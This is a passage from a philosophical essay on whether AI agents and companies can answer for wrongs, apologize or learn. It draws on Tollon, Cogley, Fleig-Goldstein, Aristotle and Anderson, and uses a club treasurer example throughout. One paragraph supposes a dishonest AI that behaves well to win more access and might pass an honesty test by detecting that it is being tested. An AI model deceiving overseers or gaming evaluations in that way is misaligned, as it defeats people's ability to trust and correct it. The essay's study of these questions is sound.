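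Legal scholars are also looking for someone who can answer for an agent's conduct. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, observe that AI agents can copy, split and merge, which makes it hard even to identify the one that caused a harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal for corporations run by AIs and owned by publicly identified humans. Victims could sue such a corporation, and its assets could be seized. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would instead attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable people. Either approach could give victims someone to claim against, though a court can order a payment more easily than a sincere apology.

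### Treating AI as something to manage

If an agent can't make amends, Shambaugh might wonder whether he should resent it. The alternative is what Strawson called the objective attitude, which means managing someone without holding them answerable. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, argues that this is the right attitude to existing AI systems. On this view, AI systems are exempt because of what they are, like very small children, whereas a passenger who spills coffee on us during turbulence is a normal agent with an excuse.

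Tollon considers three ways of holding someone responsible, taken from the philosopher David Shoemaker. We may admire or despise people for what their conduct shows about their character, but AI systems care about nothing and have no character of the right sort. We may ask people to justify their judgments, but AI systems can give only technical explanations. And we may be angry with people for giving too little weight to our interests, but AI systems can't weigh interests or take the perspective of those they harm.

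The second of these claims now looks the weakest. MJ Rathbun's posts defended its conduct in ordinary moral language, not in technical terms. Tollon could reply that producing a justification is different from judging that it is a good one. He would then need to show that the reasons an agent gives are not suitably connected to what it does, which depends partly on how particular systems work. His other two claims rest on the same premise as Magnus and colleagues' argument, that machines lack the relevant attitudes.

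Even so, the objective attitude seems a reasonable default while the premise is in dispute. It doesn't require anyone to tolerate harm. Shambaugh could ask for the agent's removal and demand that its operator take responsibility, whether or not he resented the agent. The objective attitude also lets us treat a system's good record as a reason to rely on it, without treating its apology as a further reason to trust it.

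### Whether blaming the machine excuses its makers

Magnus and colleagues worry that apologetic chatbots may mislead users about who is responsible for mistakes. Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that the more we humanize AI systems, the more easily their creators can dodge responsibility.

The reporting on Grok illustrates the danger. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects headlines from January 2026 that presented the chatbot's output as an apology, and quotes CNBC's report that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the problem. Readers could easily have concluded that the responsible party had admitted fault and was correcting it, when the remedy had to come from xAI. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the company first limited image generation and editing, then announced in mid-January that it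 had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing.

Waltermann, writing about legal responsibility in the journal *Technology and Regulation*, rejects the argument that we should not hold AI systems responsible because others could then hide behind them. She has a point, since blaming one party doesn't reduce the blame another deserves. If the club's committee ignored warnings about the treasurer, we can blame both the treasurer and the committee. So the worry doesn't prove that a machine could never be a wrongdoer, but it is a good reason not to accept a machine's apology in place of its maker's.

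When callers to a bank hear the recorded message "we apologize for the delay", they know that "we" means the bank, which can hire more staff. A chatbot's apology is worse in this respect, but an AI company could apologize in its own name for what its chatbot did and say what it will change.

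## The view that machines could answer for wrongs and learn from them

An AI company's apology for its chatbot doesn't settle whether a machine could ever answer for its own conduct. Magnus and colleagues, like Tollon, deny that current systems can, because they think these systems have no attitudes. Some philosophers reply that answering for a wrong requires less than we suppose. Others think a machine could have something that functions like guilt or commitment, whether or not it feels anything.

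### Keeping the rules

Gogoshin objected to the scaffolding view on the grounds that a person can respond well to blame without responding to moral reasons. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), she uses the same observation to argue that if people count as responsible because they can meet others' demands, and those demands mostly concern behaviour, then a robot that reliably behaves as it should is responsible too.

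Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment gives him a reason to apologize, but breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend hadn't minded. If he kept every later promise only to avoid resentment, probably nobody would find out, because we seldom ask people why they did the right thing. We usually thank a helper who only wants to impress bystanders as much as one who cares.

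Gogoshin therefore thinks that responsible agency requires only the capacity to behave reliably according to moral norms. She values moral autonomy, which means acting for the moral reasons themselves, as a higher achievement, but she doubts that praise and blame can produce it and doesn't expect it of robots. She also denies that programming disqualifies a robot from responsible agency, because parents and teachers condition children to behave well too. She leaves it to engineers to determine whether anyone can build a robot that follows moral rules.

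She concedes that robots can't feel guilty or be forgiven, and that people who blame them may be left unsatisfied and look for a human scapegoat. But she points out that we already live with people who can't give us this satisfaction, including some with addiction or mental disorder. She proposes institutions, for such people and for robots, that would help wrongdoers meet their obligations or meet those obligations for them, and would look after the people they wronged.

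This is a good reply to anyone who excludes robots because of their motives but never asks about other people's. It is less helpful after a wrong, when we do ask about people's motives. The club's members thanked their treasurer for years without wondering why she was honest, but once the £600 had gone, her reasons mattered a great deal to them. Gogoshin accepts that we look harder at motives after wrongdoing, though she thinks we still settle for superficial evidence. She also holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsible agency. By the same reasoning, a robot that kept doing harm would stop counting as responsible just when its victims wanted someone to answer for it.

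*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) also begins with human practices but denies that any capacity could make a machine answerable. It argues that being answerable is a standing people give one another. McGeer's example of the rats of Autun is a problem for this view, since the rats had the standing of defendants but still couldn't answer for eating the grain.

### Guilt as error correction

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley begins by arguing that a robot that works among people can't depend on fixed rules, since even self-checkout tills need a member of staff nearby for unusual cases. It has to learn from experience, and people learn much of how to behave from criticism and the threat of rejection. A useful social robot would therefore have to recognise blame and respond to it. It would also make mistakes, so it would need some internal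 state that prompts it to correct them.

Cogley calls this state "machine guilt". It has to represent that the robot did wrong and how serious the wrong was. These representations have to change how the robot evaluates similar actions in future, but the state doesn't have to be painful.

He applies the idea to a case from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in which an autonomous military aircraft bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. In one version, the aircraft attacks deliberately because it knows that other enemy troops recently faked a surrender and then opened fire. Rather like the entitled treasurer, it has acted on a mistaken standard. Better cameras might be enough if it had failed to see the white flags, but if it saw them and attacked anyway, criticism would have to change what the aircraft treats as a good reason to attack.

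Cogley thinks this machine would deserve blame, because blame could serve its usual purpose. People who blamed the machine would be right that the act was wrong, and the machine could acknowledge its fault and tell them that it was changing. Sparrow doubts that we could punish a machine that can't suffer. Cogley answers that people may need the pain of guilt to learn, but that it is better if a machine can learn without it. If we would miss only the pleasure of hurting a wrongdoer, we should be suspicious of that pleasure. He also suggests that engineers could design the machine to revise its standards as soon as someone tells it that it did wrong, which would make punishment unnecessary.

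All this is a good reason to build machines that accept correction, but it doesn't show that they would have anything much like guilt. A spam filter also changes when users mark its mistakes, but nobody thinks it has answered for them. Cogley could reply that the filter represents only a misplaced email, whereas his robot would represent a wrong. He would then have to explain what makes an internal state represent a wrong and not just a low score, and the state's usefulness to engineers doesn't explain that.

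People's willingness to blame a machine doesn't settle whether it can answer for wrongs either. Cogley describes a 2012 experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game where players had to find seven items. However many they found, Robovie insisted they had found only five. Afterwards, 65 per cent of the players held it at least somewhat accountable, while none would have held a vending machine accountable. But the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so those players were blaming a machine for something people had decided.

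Machine guilt would also be easy to remove. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) points out that designers can make an AI system respond to incentives and can just as easily make it stop. If guilt made the aircraft too cautious for its commander, he could have the guilt switched off before the next mission. A gang can wear down a young man's conscience, but this usually takes time, and nobody can do it by changing a setting. Anyone who trusted the aircraft because it had learned from its mistake would also have to trust the people with access to its settings.

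### A company that reacts with guilt

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, give a more detailed account of guilt without feeling, focusing on companies, which people already blame. Someone who feels guilty believes that she is to blame, keeps thinking about it, regrets what she did, and is ready to compensate the victim and change her ways. At least some of this has to follow directly from recognising the wrong, without calculating how it affects her reputation. Björnsson and Hess argue that a company can meet these conditions in every way that matters for moral responsibility.

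Their example is Acme, an imaginary chemicals manufacturer. A rival, B-Corp, accuses it of polluting a river. Acme investigates, and its board votes to accept responsibility. The company reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, and starts an expensive assessment of the damage before a clean-up. It apologizes and pays compensation because its policy is to do so whenever it has caused harm, even at some cost.

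Even if every employee privately believed that Acme was innocent, its directors could reason from the company's commitments and the evidence before them, just as they might approve a product they personally dislike. Björnsson and Hess conclude that the guilt is Acme's own. If a fuller investigation showed that B-Corp had polluted the river, Acme would withdraw its apologies and start blaming B-Corp, much as an indignant person would.

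Guilt keeps people's attention on the wrong and moves them to act without working out what they would gain. Björnsson and Hess think that policies, training and promotions can have both effects in a company. They also find a counterpart to the pain of guilt in the disruptive and unwelcome conflict between a company's habits and its changing values. They conclude that if a company can have beliefs and desires of its own, it can also have an equivalent of guilt. Readers who find corporate guilt absurd can instead conclude that companies have no beliefs or desires either.

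Björnsson and Hess mention AI only briefly, when they ask at what point machines that learn and make decisions become moral agents. Their account does give us good reason to ask whether a machine that makes amends would still do so if nobody were impressed. But Acme has an advantage over a machine because it can hire people who are good at noticing when the company has wronged someone, and their own capacity for guilt and sympathy is probably part of why they are good at it. An AI model has learned from what such people wrote, which may not be enough. The Acme example is therefore a better argument that an agent can rely on other people's feelings than that it can do without feeling altogether.

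### Commitment and how to test for it

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, thinks an accountable agent has to be committed to rules as well as follow them. He takes his account of commitment from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, who holds that someone committed to a norm must be prepared to criticize herself, or accept criticism from others, when she falls short of it, and to do better. The knowing treasurer could therefore have been committed to honesty even while she was taking the money, and someone else could leave the account alone for years without that commitment.

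Tending to do something, or being prone to develop that tendency, is not the same as being committed to it. For example, someone who could easily get hooked on social media need not think he ought to scroll.

Fleig-Goldstein argues that current methods for looking inside an AI system can't reliably identify its beliefs, let alone its commitments. He proposes testing its behaviour instead. The best strategy for reaching a goal depends on a system's limits, such as how much it can remember or how long it can think. The tester tightens or loosens one of these limits and checks whether the system still does as well as it can under the new limit, switching strategies if the old one is no longer best. Fleig-Goldstein calls this ability "meta-reflection".

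For example, suppose the club is choosing between two programs for paying members' expenses. The goal is to pay every valid claim once. Each program compares every new claim with its stored record of the last 500 payments, and neither makes a mistake all year. Then someone cuts their memory to 50 payments. In June, the first program compares a claim for a train ticket with its 50 stored payments, finds no match, and pays it, although it already paid for the same ticket in March. The second program detects that its records no longer go back to March. It starts keeping a compact list of claim numbers and sends the secretary any claim that it can't check itself.

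Later, someone raises the memory limit to 5,000 payments. The first program still checks only 500, while the second checks all of them and finds a duplicate from two years ago. The programs had identical records until then, but the first was only conforming to the rule. The second passes the test, at least for memory.

Few systems could cope with every possible change, so commitments come in degrees. One vegan eats meat if a restaurant has nothing else, and another holds out until he is starving on a desert island. Fleig-Goldstein calls one commitment stronger than another only if everything that would defeat the stronger one would also defeat the weaker one, and some other things would defeat only the weaker one. If one vegan gives in only to hunger and another only to embarrassment, neither has the stronger commitment.

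Fleig-Goldstein finds limited commitments in language models. GPT-3, an early model, would often agree that three plus three is seven if the user insisted, but GPT-4 kept to the right answer. He takes this as a sign of commitment to a norm of reasoning. Some image generators, when asked for a room with no elephant, drew an elephant, and when corrected, apologized and drew another. He thinks the first mistake shows little, but that repeating it after correction shows how limited the system's commitment is. Newer models do better with such requests.

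Fleig-Goldstein judges failures by what caused them. We would excuse a driver who missed a speed sign because another car was overtaking dangerously. If he missed it because he was upset about work, he would deserve a ticket but could keep his licence. A driver caught drunk by the police three times should lose his licence. For Fleig-Goldstein, the difference depends mainly on whether the driver could reasonably be expected to improve, and whether he can improve enough.

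Fleig-Goldstein regards an agent that can't improve enough as incompetent, and thinks we may exclude or confine it but not treat it as deserving retribution. On this view, no agent can be both accountable and unable to reform, because being able to reform is part of what makes an agent accountable. McGeer, by contrast, generally allows us to blame people who ignore every complaint.

### Whether a machine without feelings could care

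The junior member might still object that a program which corrects its mistakes doesn't care about him. The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall makes a similar objection about companies. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she argues that we can blame only those who experience guilt, that guilt requires feelings, and that companies have none. She doesn't think this permits companies to do wrong.

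In *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, Shoemaker (2019) develops the objection in a reply to Björnsson and Hess. He grants that a company could have a working equivalent of guilt, which moves people to repair what they have done. But he thinks the aim of angry blame is remorse. The friend left alone on moving day wants the man in the bar to see what he did from the friend's point of view, and to find it painful. Apologies and compensation matter to the friend mainly as signs of this. If the friend learned that the man had offered them without feeling remorse, he would probably take back his forgiveness.

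Shoemaker argues that remorse has no functional equivalent. The victim wants the wrongdoer to see the loss through the victim's eyes, which a company can't do, and he thinks this matters more to remorse than changing behaviour or supplying information. He still thinks a company can be blameworthy in one way without being a suitable target for anger, because there is more than one kind of responsibility.

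He seems right about what many victims want. But his example of faked remorse is less decisive than it looks, because the man in the bar has also deceived his friend. A machine could tell the junior member that it feels nothing, and still explain correctly why the grant was his and how losing it harmed him. The junior member might find this a poor substitute for remorse, but he would have no reason to resent the machine for deceiving him.

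In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that moral agents without consciousness could exist. She introduces the problem by imagining an alien who speaks English and gets along with humans, and asks whether it would matter to the alien's moral agency if its brain turned out to be made of gummy worms. She defines moral agency by what an agent can do. *Artificial Persons* (2026) also argues that systems without any experience could in principle meet its conditions for being persons. But Semler thinks a lack of consciousness would prevent an artificial moral agent from playing certain roles in the moral community. This is compatible with Shoemaker's point, since a machine might be able to answer for a wrong without being able to offer its victim remorse.

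The word "care" can also be read in different ways. For Björnsson and Hess, an agent cares in the way responsibility requires if it notices what matters morally, responds to it without an ulterior motive, and re-examines its priorities after failing to respond. A payments program could conceivably do all this for the junior member. Someone who agrees with Baier that trust depends on good will may say that the program still wouldn't wish him well. Hawley, who requires only that people meet their commitments, would have less reason to object.

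If the club is deciding whether to give a program access to its account, a more practical worry is that the program might not notice when it is hurting someone. People often notice because they sympathize with the person, before anyone has told them what to look for. A program without sympathy would need another way. The members could test whether it has one by giving it cases in which an ordinary payment would harm somebody in a way that no rule mentions.

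### Whether persistence is the same as commitment

Another objection is that Fleig-Goldstein's test isn't specific to morality. He accepts that a system can be committed to any goal, including winning at chess. If a smart toaster could keep toasting when unplugged, fetch bread from the bread box and order more when the box was empty, he would call it committed to toasting. He would even allow that a stream finding its way around rocks has something similar but much weaker. But he doesn't think toasters or streams are responsible agents, because a responsible agent needs strong enough commitments to the relevant norms.

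But a system can pursue a goal persistently without thinking that it ought to. A resourceful drug addict might find new supplies as his money and energy run out, while wishing that he could stop. He isn't committed to the drug in Bilgrami's sense, because he wouldn't criticize himself for missing a dose. Fleig-Goldstein replies that the addict would stop using if somebody strengthened his self-control, so testing him with more resources as well as fewer would distinguish him from someone who is committed.

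The reply doesn't work for a system that doesn't reconsider what it does. Suppose the club also tells its second program to pay every bill on time, and the program is just as good at adapting to this goal. One month the account runs low, so the program pays the hall deposit out of the junior member's travel grant. It has done much the same thing as the treasurer, and more memory would not make it reconsider. Fleig-Goldstein could say that the program was committed to punctuality and not to respecting members' money, and that the club should have tested for the second. That seems fair, but then we can't call being good at adapting a virtue until we know what goal the system is adapting to.

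*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes a related distinction between free will and moral responsibility. On its account, an agent has free will if it acts intentionally, can choose between alternatives and controls what it does. Moral responsibility also requires moral cognition, which non-human animals largely lack even though they can meet the conditions for free will. A program could therefore choose how to pay the hall deposit without being able to consider whether it had the right to spend the grant.

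A further problem is that a dishonest system might keep perfect accounts for years so that the club will give it access to more money. Fleig-Goldstein says such a system really is committed to good conduct, but only as a means to its larger aim of deceiving people. He adds that we face the same problem with one another, and mentions Plato's story of the ring of Gyges, which made its wearer invisible and so let him do wrong without being caught. The club could run a similar test by letting the program believe that nobody would ever audit the accounts. But a dishonest program might pass if it could tell that it was being tested.

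Semler thinks a responsible moral agent needs not only persistence but also moral understanding and the ability to respond to moral reasons. If a program with that understanding were told that the grant belonged to the junior member, it would also leave alone the money members had collected for a hospice.

Semler concludes that the language models and trial-and-error learning systems she examined were not moral agents. They had only minimal moral competence, and she argues that they lacked the mental states needed to act intentionally. She finished the thesis in January 2025, and models have become far more capable since, so her standards may now be more useful than her verdict. She also separates agents whose acts can be wrong from agents who can be held responsible. If the payments program were only the first kind, it could wrong the junior member without being answerable to him.

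Semler thinks it is wrong to hand moral decisions to machines until they meet her standards, even if they decide reliably and accurately, because mere behaviour would then replace what should be moral action. Gogoshin might ask whether the members had relied on anything more than their treasurer's behaviour, since they never asked about her reasons while the accounts balanced. The members could answer that when the money went missing, they were at least able to ask her why.

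## How someone with mistaken standards can come to correct them

The entitled treasurer took the £600 because she thought her unpaid work gave her a right to a short loan. When the members object, she considers the objection, as she should, but she judges it by the standard they are objecting to. The members therefore seem ungrateful to her, and more so the angrier they get.

To correct a mistaken standard, a person has to recognise a reason against it. But she relies on her standards to tell good reasons from bad ones, so she may reject the criticism she most needs. The treasurer who knew she was doing wrong does not have this problem, because she already agrees with her critics about the money.

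### Aristotle's incurable people

Book VII of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* contrasts two people who pursue bodily pleasures to excess. The one who lacks self-control means to stop at two cups of wine, drinks five and regrets it. The other, whom translators call intemperate or self-indulgent, drinks five because he thinks he should. He stands by his choice, so he has no regrets, and according to Book VII nobody can cure a person who can't repent. Aristotle compares lack of self-control to epilepsy, which comes and goes, and vice to consumption, which is continuous. He also says that vice is "unconscious of itself".

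The knowing treasurer resembles the first drinker, and the entitled treasurer resembles the second, though Aristotle is describing a whole way of life and the entitled treasurer may be wrong about only one thing. Aristotle also doubts that arguing with someone like the second drinker would help. People deciding what to do start from their goals, much as a mathematical proof starts from assumptions it doesn't prove. In Aristotle's view, people learn the right goals through good habits or a good nature, not through argument.

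In Book III, Aristotle adds that an unjust person can't become just merely by wishing it. A man who ruined his health by ignoring his doctor can't wish himself well, and a man who has dropped a stone down a hole can't get it back, although he didn't have to drop it. His main point is that people are responsible for their bad characters even when they can no longer change them at will.

Aristotle allows ways to change other than wishing, but interpreters disagree about what they are. *Aristotle on Improving One's Character* (2000) argues that by "incurable" Aristotle means only that persuasion and punishment won't work, so a vicious person could still become motivated to reform from within. By contrast, Ramos-Umaña (2019), in *Sobre la reformación del carácter en la obra de Aristóteles*, argues that somebody else has to make a vicious person start acting virtuously, because people acquire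 a character by repeating the actions that go with it and a vicious person never willingly does virtuous ones. For example, a moneylender might return what he owes only because he fears punishment, but if he does this often enough he may begin to form a different habit. Ramos-Umaña cites a passage in Aristotle's *Categories* in which a bad man, once led into better ways of living and thinking, makes a little progress and then finds further progress easier.

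This gives the club another reason to require two signatures, besides keeping the money safe. Each time the treasurer who feels entitled to the money has to ask another officer to approve a payment, she practises treating it as other people's, whether or not she agrees that it is.

Another difficulty is that Aristotle seems to contradict himself. In Book IX he says that bad people are full of regret and can't bear to be alone with their memories. Müller (2015), in *Aristotle on Vice*, finds two pictures of the vicious person in Aristotle. One is of a man of principle whose values are wrong. According to Solis, in *Curable and Incurable Vice in Aristotle*, Müller prefers the other, in which bad people have no real commitments and pursue whatever seems pleasant at the moment. Solis thinks Aristotle is describing two kinds of bad people, curable ones who regret what they have done and incurable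 ones who don't. This would explain why Aristotle advises helping a friend who has turned bad if he can still reform, and ending the friendship if he can't.

Solis illustrates the difference with two men, Connor and Igor, who both grew up thinking that a good life consists mainly of pleasure. Connor once took a holiday in a place where people disapproved of overindulgence. He restrained himself to fit in and came to see the value of moderation. He began overindulging again when he got home, but he never entirely lost the wish to be moderate, and he now feels disgusted by his behaviour without being able to say why. Igor never had such an experience and has no regrets, and Solis calls him incurable.

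Yet Connor apparently had no regrets before his holiday either. If the holiday gave him the wish that makes him curable, perhaps a similar experience could do the same for Igor. Solis allows that his test holds only for the most part, and that a catastrophe might reform even an extremely bad person. So a lack of regret seems to show only that someone won't change while his circumstances stay the same, not that he can't change. The entitled treasurer, for example, has no regrets on the day she borrows the money, but she might come to regret it after meeting the boy who missed his competition.

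### Learning from what happens

The treasurer's feelings about borrowing can change before her opinion does. Psychologists explain a good deal of everyday learning with a simple rule. We expect an action to turn out a certain way, we see how it does turn out, and we move our expectation part of the way towards the result:

new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

The learning rate is a fraction that sets how much one experience changes us. Engineers also use versions of this learning rule to train AI models.

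Suppose the treasurer had taken three smaller loans before the £600. At first borrowing felt slightly wrong to her, say −4 on a scale from −10 to 10. Each loan went well and felt like a 6. If her learning rate is one half, the value she gives borrowing rises to 1 after the first loan, 3.5 after the second and 4.75 after the third. She has lost her misgivings without deciding they were mistaken. If the fourth loan ends in a painful scene with the junior member, which feels like −8, the value falls to about −1.6, and borrowing feels slightly wrong again.

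In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) uses research on this kind of learning to explain moral judgment. The paper distinguishes two ways of valuing an action. One is to value the action itself according to how it turned out in the past. The other is to use a mental model of causes and effects to work out what the action would lead to. Someone who has moved the cups to a new cupboard may still reach for the old one out of habit, although she could say where the cups are if she stopped to think. The treasurer's ease about borrowing also came from habit. By thinking about causes and effects, she could have traced the money from the account to the travel grant and then to the boy, but she would have had to stop and ask who was waiting for it.

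The rule doesn't specify whose losses count as a bad result. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, argues that other people's losses count too, because we simulate what they feel. He cites an experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues in which adults, on the whole, paid more to prevent a small electric shock to a stranger than to themselves. By about the age of four, children in many cultures treat hurting someone as more serious than breaking a rule that adults made up, and they resist hurting others even if an adult makes a new rule requiring it. Railton thinks we learn about right and wrong with the same general abilities we use to learn about causes, rather than with a special moral faculty.

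Railton gives the example of children in meat-eating families who refuse to eat meat, some from about the age of six. They cite animal suffering as their reason more often than vegetarian children from vegetarian families do. Nearly everyone they know eats meat, so they can't have learned this standard just by copying their families. Their concern for others' suffering, which their families presumably encouraged, led them to reject something else their families taught them.

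The treasurer could learn in a similar way. She might expect the junior member to grumble about bookkeeping, then find that he had trained all winter for the competition. She may feel awful before she concedes that she did anything wrong, and then start to wonder why a perk she considered harmless would make her feel this way.

But this kind of learning depends on what a person has experienced. Railton accepts that people's experience of society is usually unrepresentative, because they are born into a particular family and social position, and he thinks they learn much of their prejudice this way. He argues that they can unlearn it through wider experience, especially by working with members of other groups towards a common goal. His main historical example is the rapid change in attitudes to gay people after many of them came out. Laws and television also changed in those decades, so we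 can't tell from this example how much of the change came from personal contact. Still, it suggests that the treasurer might learn more from helping to run the junior team than from going over the accounts alone again.

Greene (2017) replies to Railton that even very sophisticated learning can produce systematically misguided intuitions. The treasurer's three quiet loans are a small example. She learned exactly what the rule predicts, but her conclusion was wrong because the people who might have suffered were not there to show her the harm.

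She may also learn the wrong thing from the painful scene. Deciding that the loan went badly because the boy was hurt would give her a reason not to borrow, but she may decide instead that it went badly because someone found out, which would give her a reason to hide the next loan better. *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance* (Morris and Cushman, 2018) uses the theory of reward-based learning to compare people's reasons for obeying norms, and fear of getting caught is an obvious one. Even a real dislike of borrowing would not amount to thinking it wrong, just as many people dislike cold showers without disapproving of them.

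Sympathy can also go wrong. Railton reports that people who are more distressed by others' suffering than concerned to relieve it tend to withdraw when helping would require a large sacrifice. A treasurer like this might feel terrible about the boy and cope by avoiding him.

### Judging like cases alike

A friend could instead ask the treasurer about something she already has firm views on. Suppose the groundsman, who also works unpaid, borrowed her car for a weekend without asking and returned it with a full tank. She would be furious. But he worked hard, meant no harm and gave back what he took, which is everything she says in her own defence. She would then have to find a relevant difference between the two cases or change her mind about one of them.

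Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this moral consistency reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* presents their view as an optimistic response to the finding that people judge moral cases both by quick emotional reactions and by slower thought, which often clash. Comparing cases gives people a way to deal with the clash. It also helps with the circle, since the treasurer only has to apply to herself the standard she applies to the groundsman, without accepting any of the members' standards.

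This can go wrong in at least two ways. She may invent a difference between the two cases by saying that the car belongs to her alone, whereas the account belongs to all the members, including her. If she would never have accepted this excuse from another officer, she is rationalising. Or she may resolve the inconsistency in the wrong direction and decide that the groundsman was welcome to the car after all, since giving up either judgment would make her consistent. The way her friend asks could also influence her answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgments about imaginary cases can depend on the order in which people hear them, even among professional philosophers.

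The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) finds that arguments from the Golden Rule did little to overcome the moral biases that sustained American slavery. The Golden Rule, which asks people to treat others as they would want to be treated, is one of the simplest arguments from consistency. But a slaveholder who had grown up believing that black people were a different sort of being could deny that the cases were alike.

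Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, are more hopeful. They argue that consistency reasoning, reasoning from principles and taking other people's views as evidence can all improve attitudes and behaviour on matters such as charitable giving, gay rights and eating meat. They think reasoning is particularly effective among people who trust one another. This makes the two views easier to reconcile, since slaveholders rarely trusted the people arguing with them. It also suggests that the question about the car should come from a friend on the committee rather than the member who shouted at her.

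### Aiming at a value one only partly grasps

So far the treasurer has changed only because something bothered her. In *Aspiration*, the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who set out to acquire a value they don't yet have, such as students who want to appreciate music and people thinking of becoming parents. They can't fully understand why the value matters until they have it, so it is puzzling how they could have a good reason to pursue it.

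Callard answers that they act on what she calls proleptic reasons, which the publisher's description of her book (Porchlight Books, *Aspiration*) explains as acknowledged defective versions of the reasons they will have later. McGeer used the same word for blame that helps to create the capacity it presupposes. In both cases, someone acts on something that doesn't fully exist yet. Thomason's review of the book, *Aspiration*, explains that Callard doesn't think people become parents in a single leap. They imagine having children, watch other people's and read about it, and the moment of decision is only one part of a longer, uneven change.

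Suppose the treasurer remembers a predecessor who bought her own stamps for club letters. The treasurer always thought this was fussy, but she also admired it, and she suspects that her predecessor understood something about the job that she has missed. She starts to buy her own stamps. If asked why, she could only say that it seemed to be how a good treasurer behaves. After a year of keeping her money and the club's apart in small matters, she may find it obvious that she can't borrow from the account.

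In this way, someone can move towards a better standard without already holding it, if she thinks her present one falls short. Callard adds that such people need parents, teachers and coaches: "Aspirants are characteristically needy people" (quoted in DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self*). But her account is little help to someone who is content with his standards. It explains how Connor might continue to improve once he has begun to doubt his way of life, but it doesn't explain how Igor could begin to doubt his.

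*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review, objects that Callard's aspirants respect the value they are pursuing but have no desire to pursue it, which leaves them with no reason to do so. This seems right about many cases. If the treasurer felt only a cool respect for her predecessor, she would probably stop buying stamps within a month. But Callard could allow a little admiration or curiosity from the start without giving up her main point, that the aspirant's understanding of the value is incomplete.

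Someone who doesn't yet understand a value can also mistake its outward signs for the value itself. The treasurer might end up wanting to look scrupulous, and buy her stamps in public while inflating her mileage claims.

### Pressure from the people she wronged

A person who benefits from her standard has a motive not to examine it. Anderson argues that people use moral principles to settle conflicts, so these principles tend to become biased in favour of whoever has more power. An enslaver who considered alone whether slavery was just would have had a financial reason to conclude that it was.

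On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Brown argues that many civilisations questioned slavery, and slaves themselves periodically attacked it, but there was no lasting and successful campaign against it before the British movement of the 1700s. He concludes that abolition was not inevitable. People had plenty of time to think about slavery, so if thinking about it were enough to make them reject it, we would expect several such campaigns.

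The Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) describes Anderson's view that it took many kinds of people, acting as well as talking, to work out what was wrong with slavery. A slaveholder could use his own standards to reject an argument against slavery, but he could not run a plantation alone if its workers rebelled or left. Their resistance could change his situation without first persuading him, and it made it harder to believe that enslaved people accepted their condition.

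Abolition left open what freedom required. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson treats post-slavery societies, including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, as "experiments in living", in which people test a moral principle by trying to live by it. She thinks such experiments are more likely to correct bias when everyone they affect helps design and interpret them. Planters might have counted an experiment as a success if former slaves worked quietly for wages on the same estates, but many freed people in Jamaica wanted their own land. Anderson argues that freed people helped shape how others understood freedom by fighting over the terms of their work.

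The junior member has much less at stake, but he could use the same method on a small scale. If the treasurer ignores his letter, he and his friends can withhold their subscriptions until she answers him at a meeting. She may come only because she needs the money, but she will have to hear from someone who knows the harm her loan did. The members could also ask the juniors to help write the new rules on borrowing, and review the results with them after a year.

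The members who put pressure on her might be the ones with the wrong standard. They too judge by their own standards, and winning a vote doesn't make them right. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how we can know that the worldwide change of mind about slavery was moral learning without assuming that our present view is correct. Her answer, as explained in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023), is to look at how the change came about. If people changed their norms through a process that reduced bias or tested the norms in practice, we have some reason to think the new ones are better. In the club, it would matter whether the juniors got a hearing and whether officers who wanted loans themselves had the deciding vote. We still need some moral judgment to recognise a bias, so this doesn't avoid circularity completely, but people who disagree about borrowing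 can often agree that nobody should be the only judge of her own case.

Pressure can also change what people do without changing their standards. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it made many former slaves spend most of the week working for their old masters as unpaid "apprentices". Planters could obey the new law and still think they were entitled to other people's labour. In the same way, the treasurer might stop taking loans but vote herself a large "honorarium".

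### When nearly everyone shares the mistake

If the treasurer of every nearby club borrows from its funds and nobody has ever complained, the entitled treasurer has little reason to suspect that she is doing wrong. Van Schoelandt's view implies that the members also have less reason to resent her. Cheshire Calhoun discusses such cases in "Responsibility and Reproach" (1989), focusing mainly on sexist and other oppressive practices that most people in a society consider normal. She calls settings where such practices seem normal "abnormal moral contexts".

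According to *Relating Responsibly*, an essay on Calhoun's paper, she holds that oppressive behaviour need not come from a culpable flaw, and that in such contexts we may reproach people whether or not they are blameworthy. She also argues that holding people responsible there is either justifiable or has a point, but not both. The two treasurers help to show why. The knowing treasurer deserves reproach but already knows the rule. The entitled treasurer needs to learn it, but she may not deserve reproach for not knowing it if everyone around her borrows.

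Calhoun thinks it can still be reasonable to reproach the treasurer, because reproach is a means of social change (Question Journal, 2019). If the members excused every treasurer who didn't know better, nobody would hear that borrowing was wrong, and the next treasurer would be just as ignorant. When somebody says, "That was his money, and you had no right to it," the treasurer may learn the standard for the first time.

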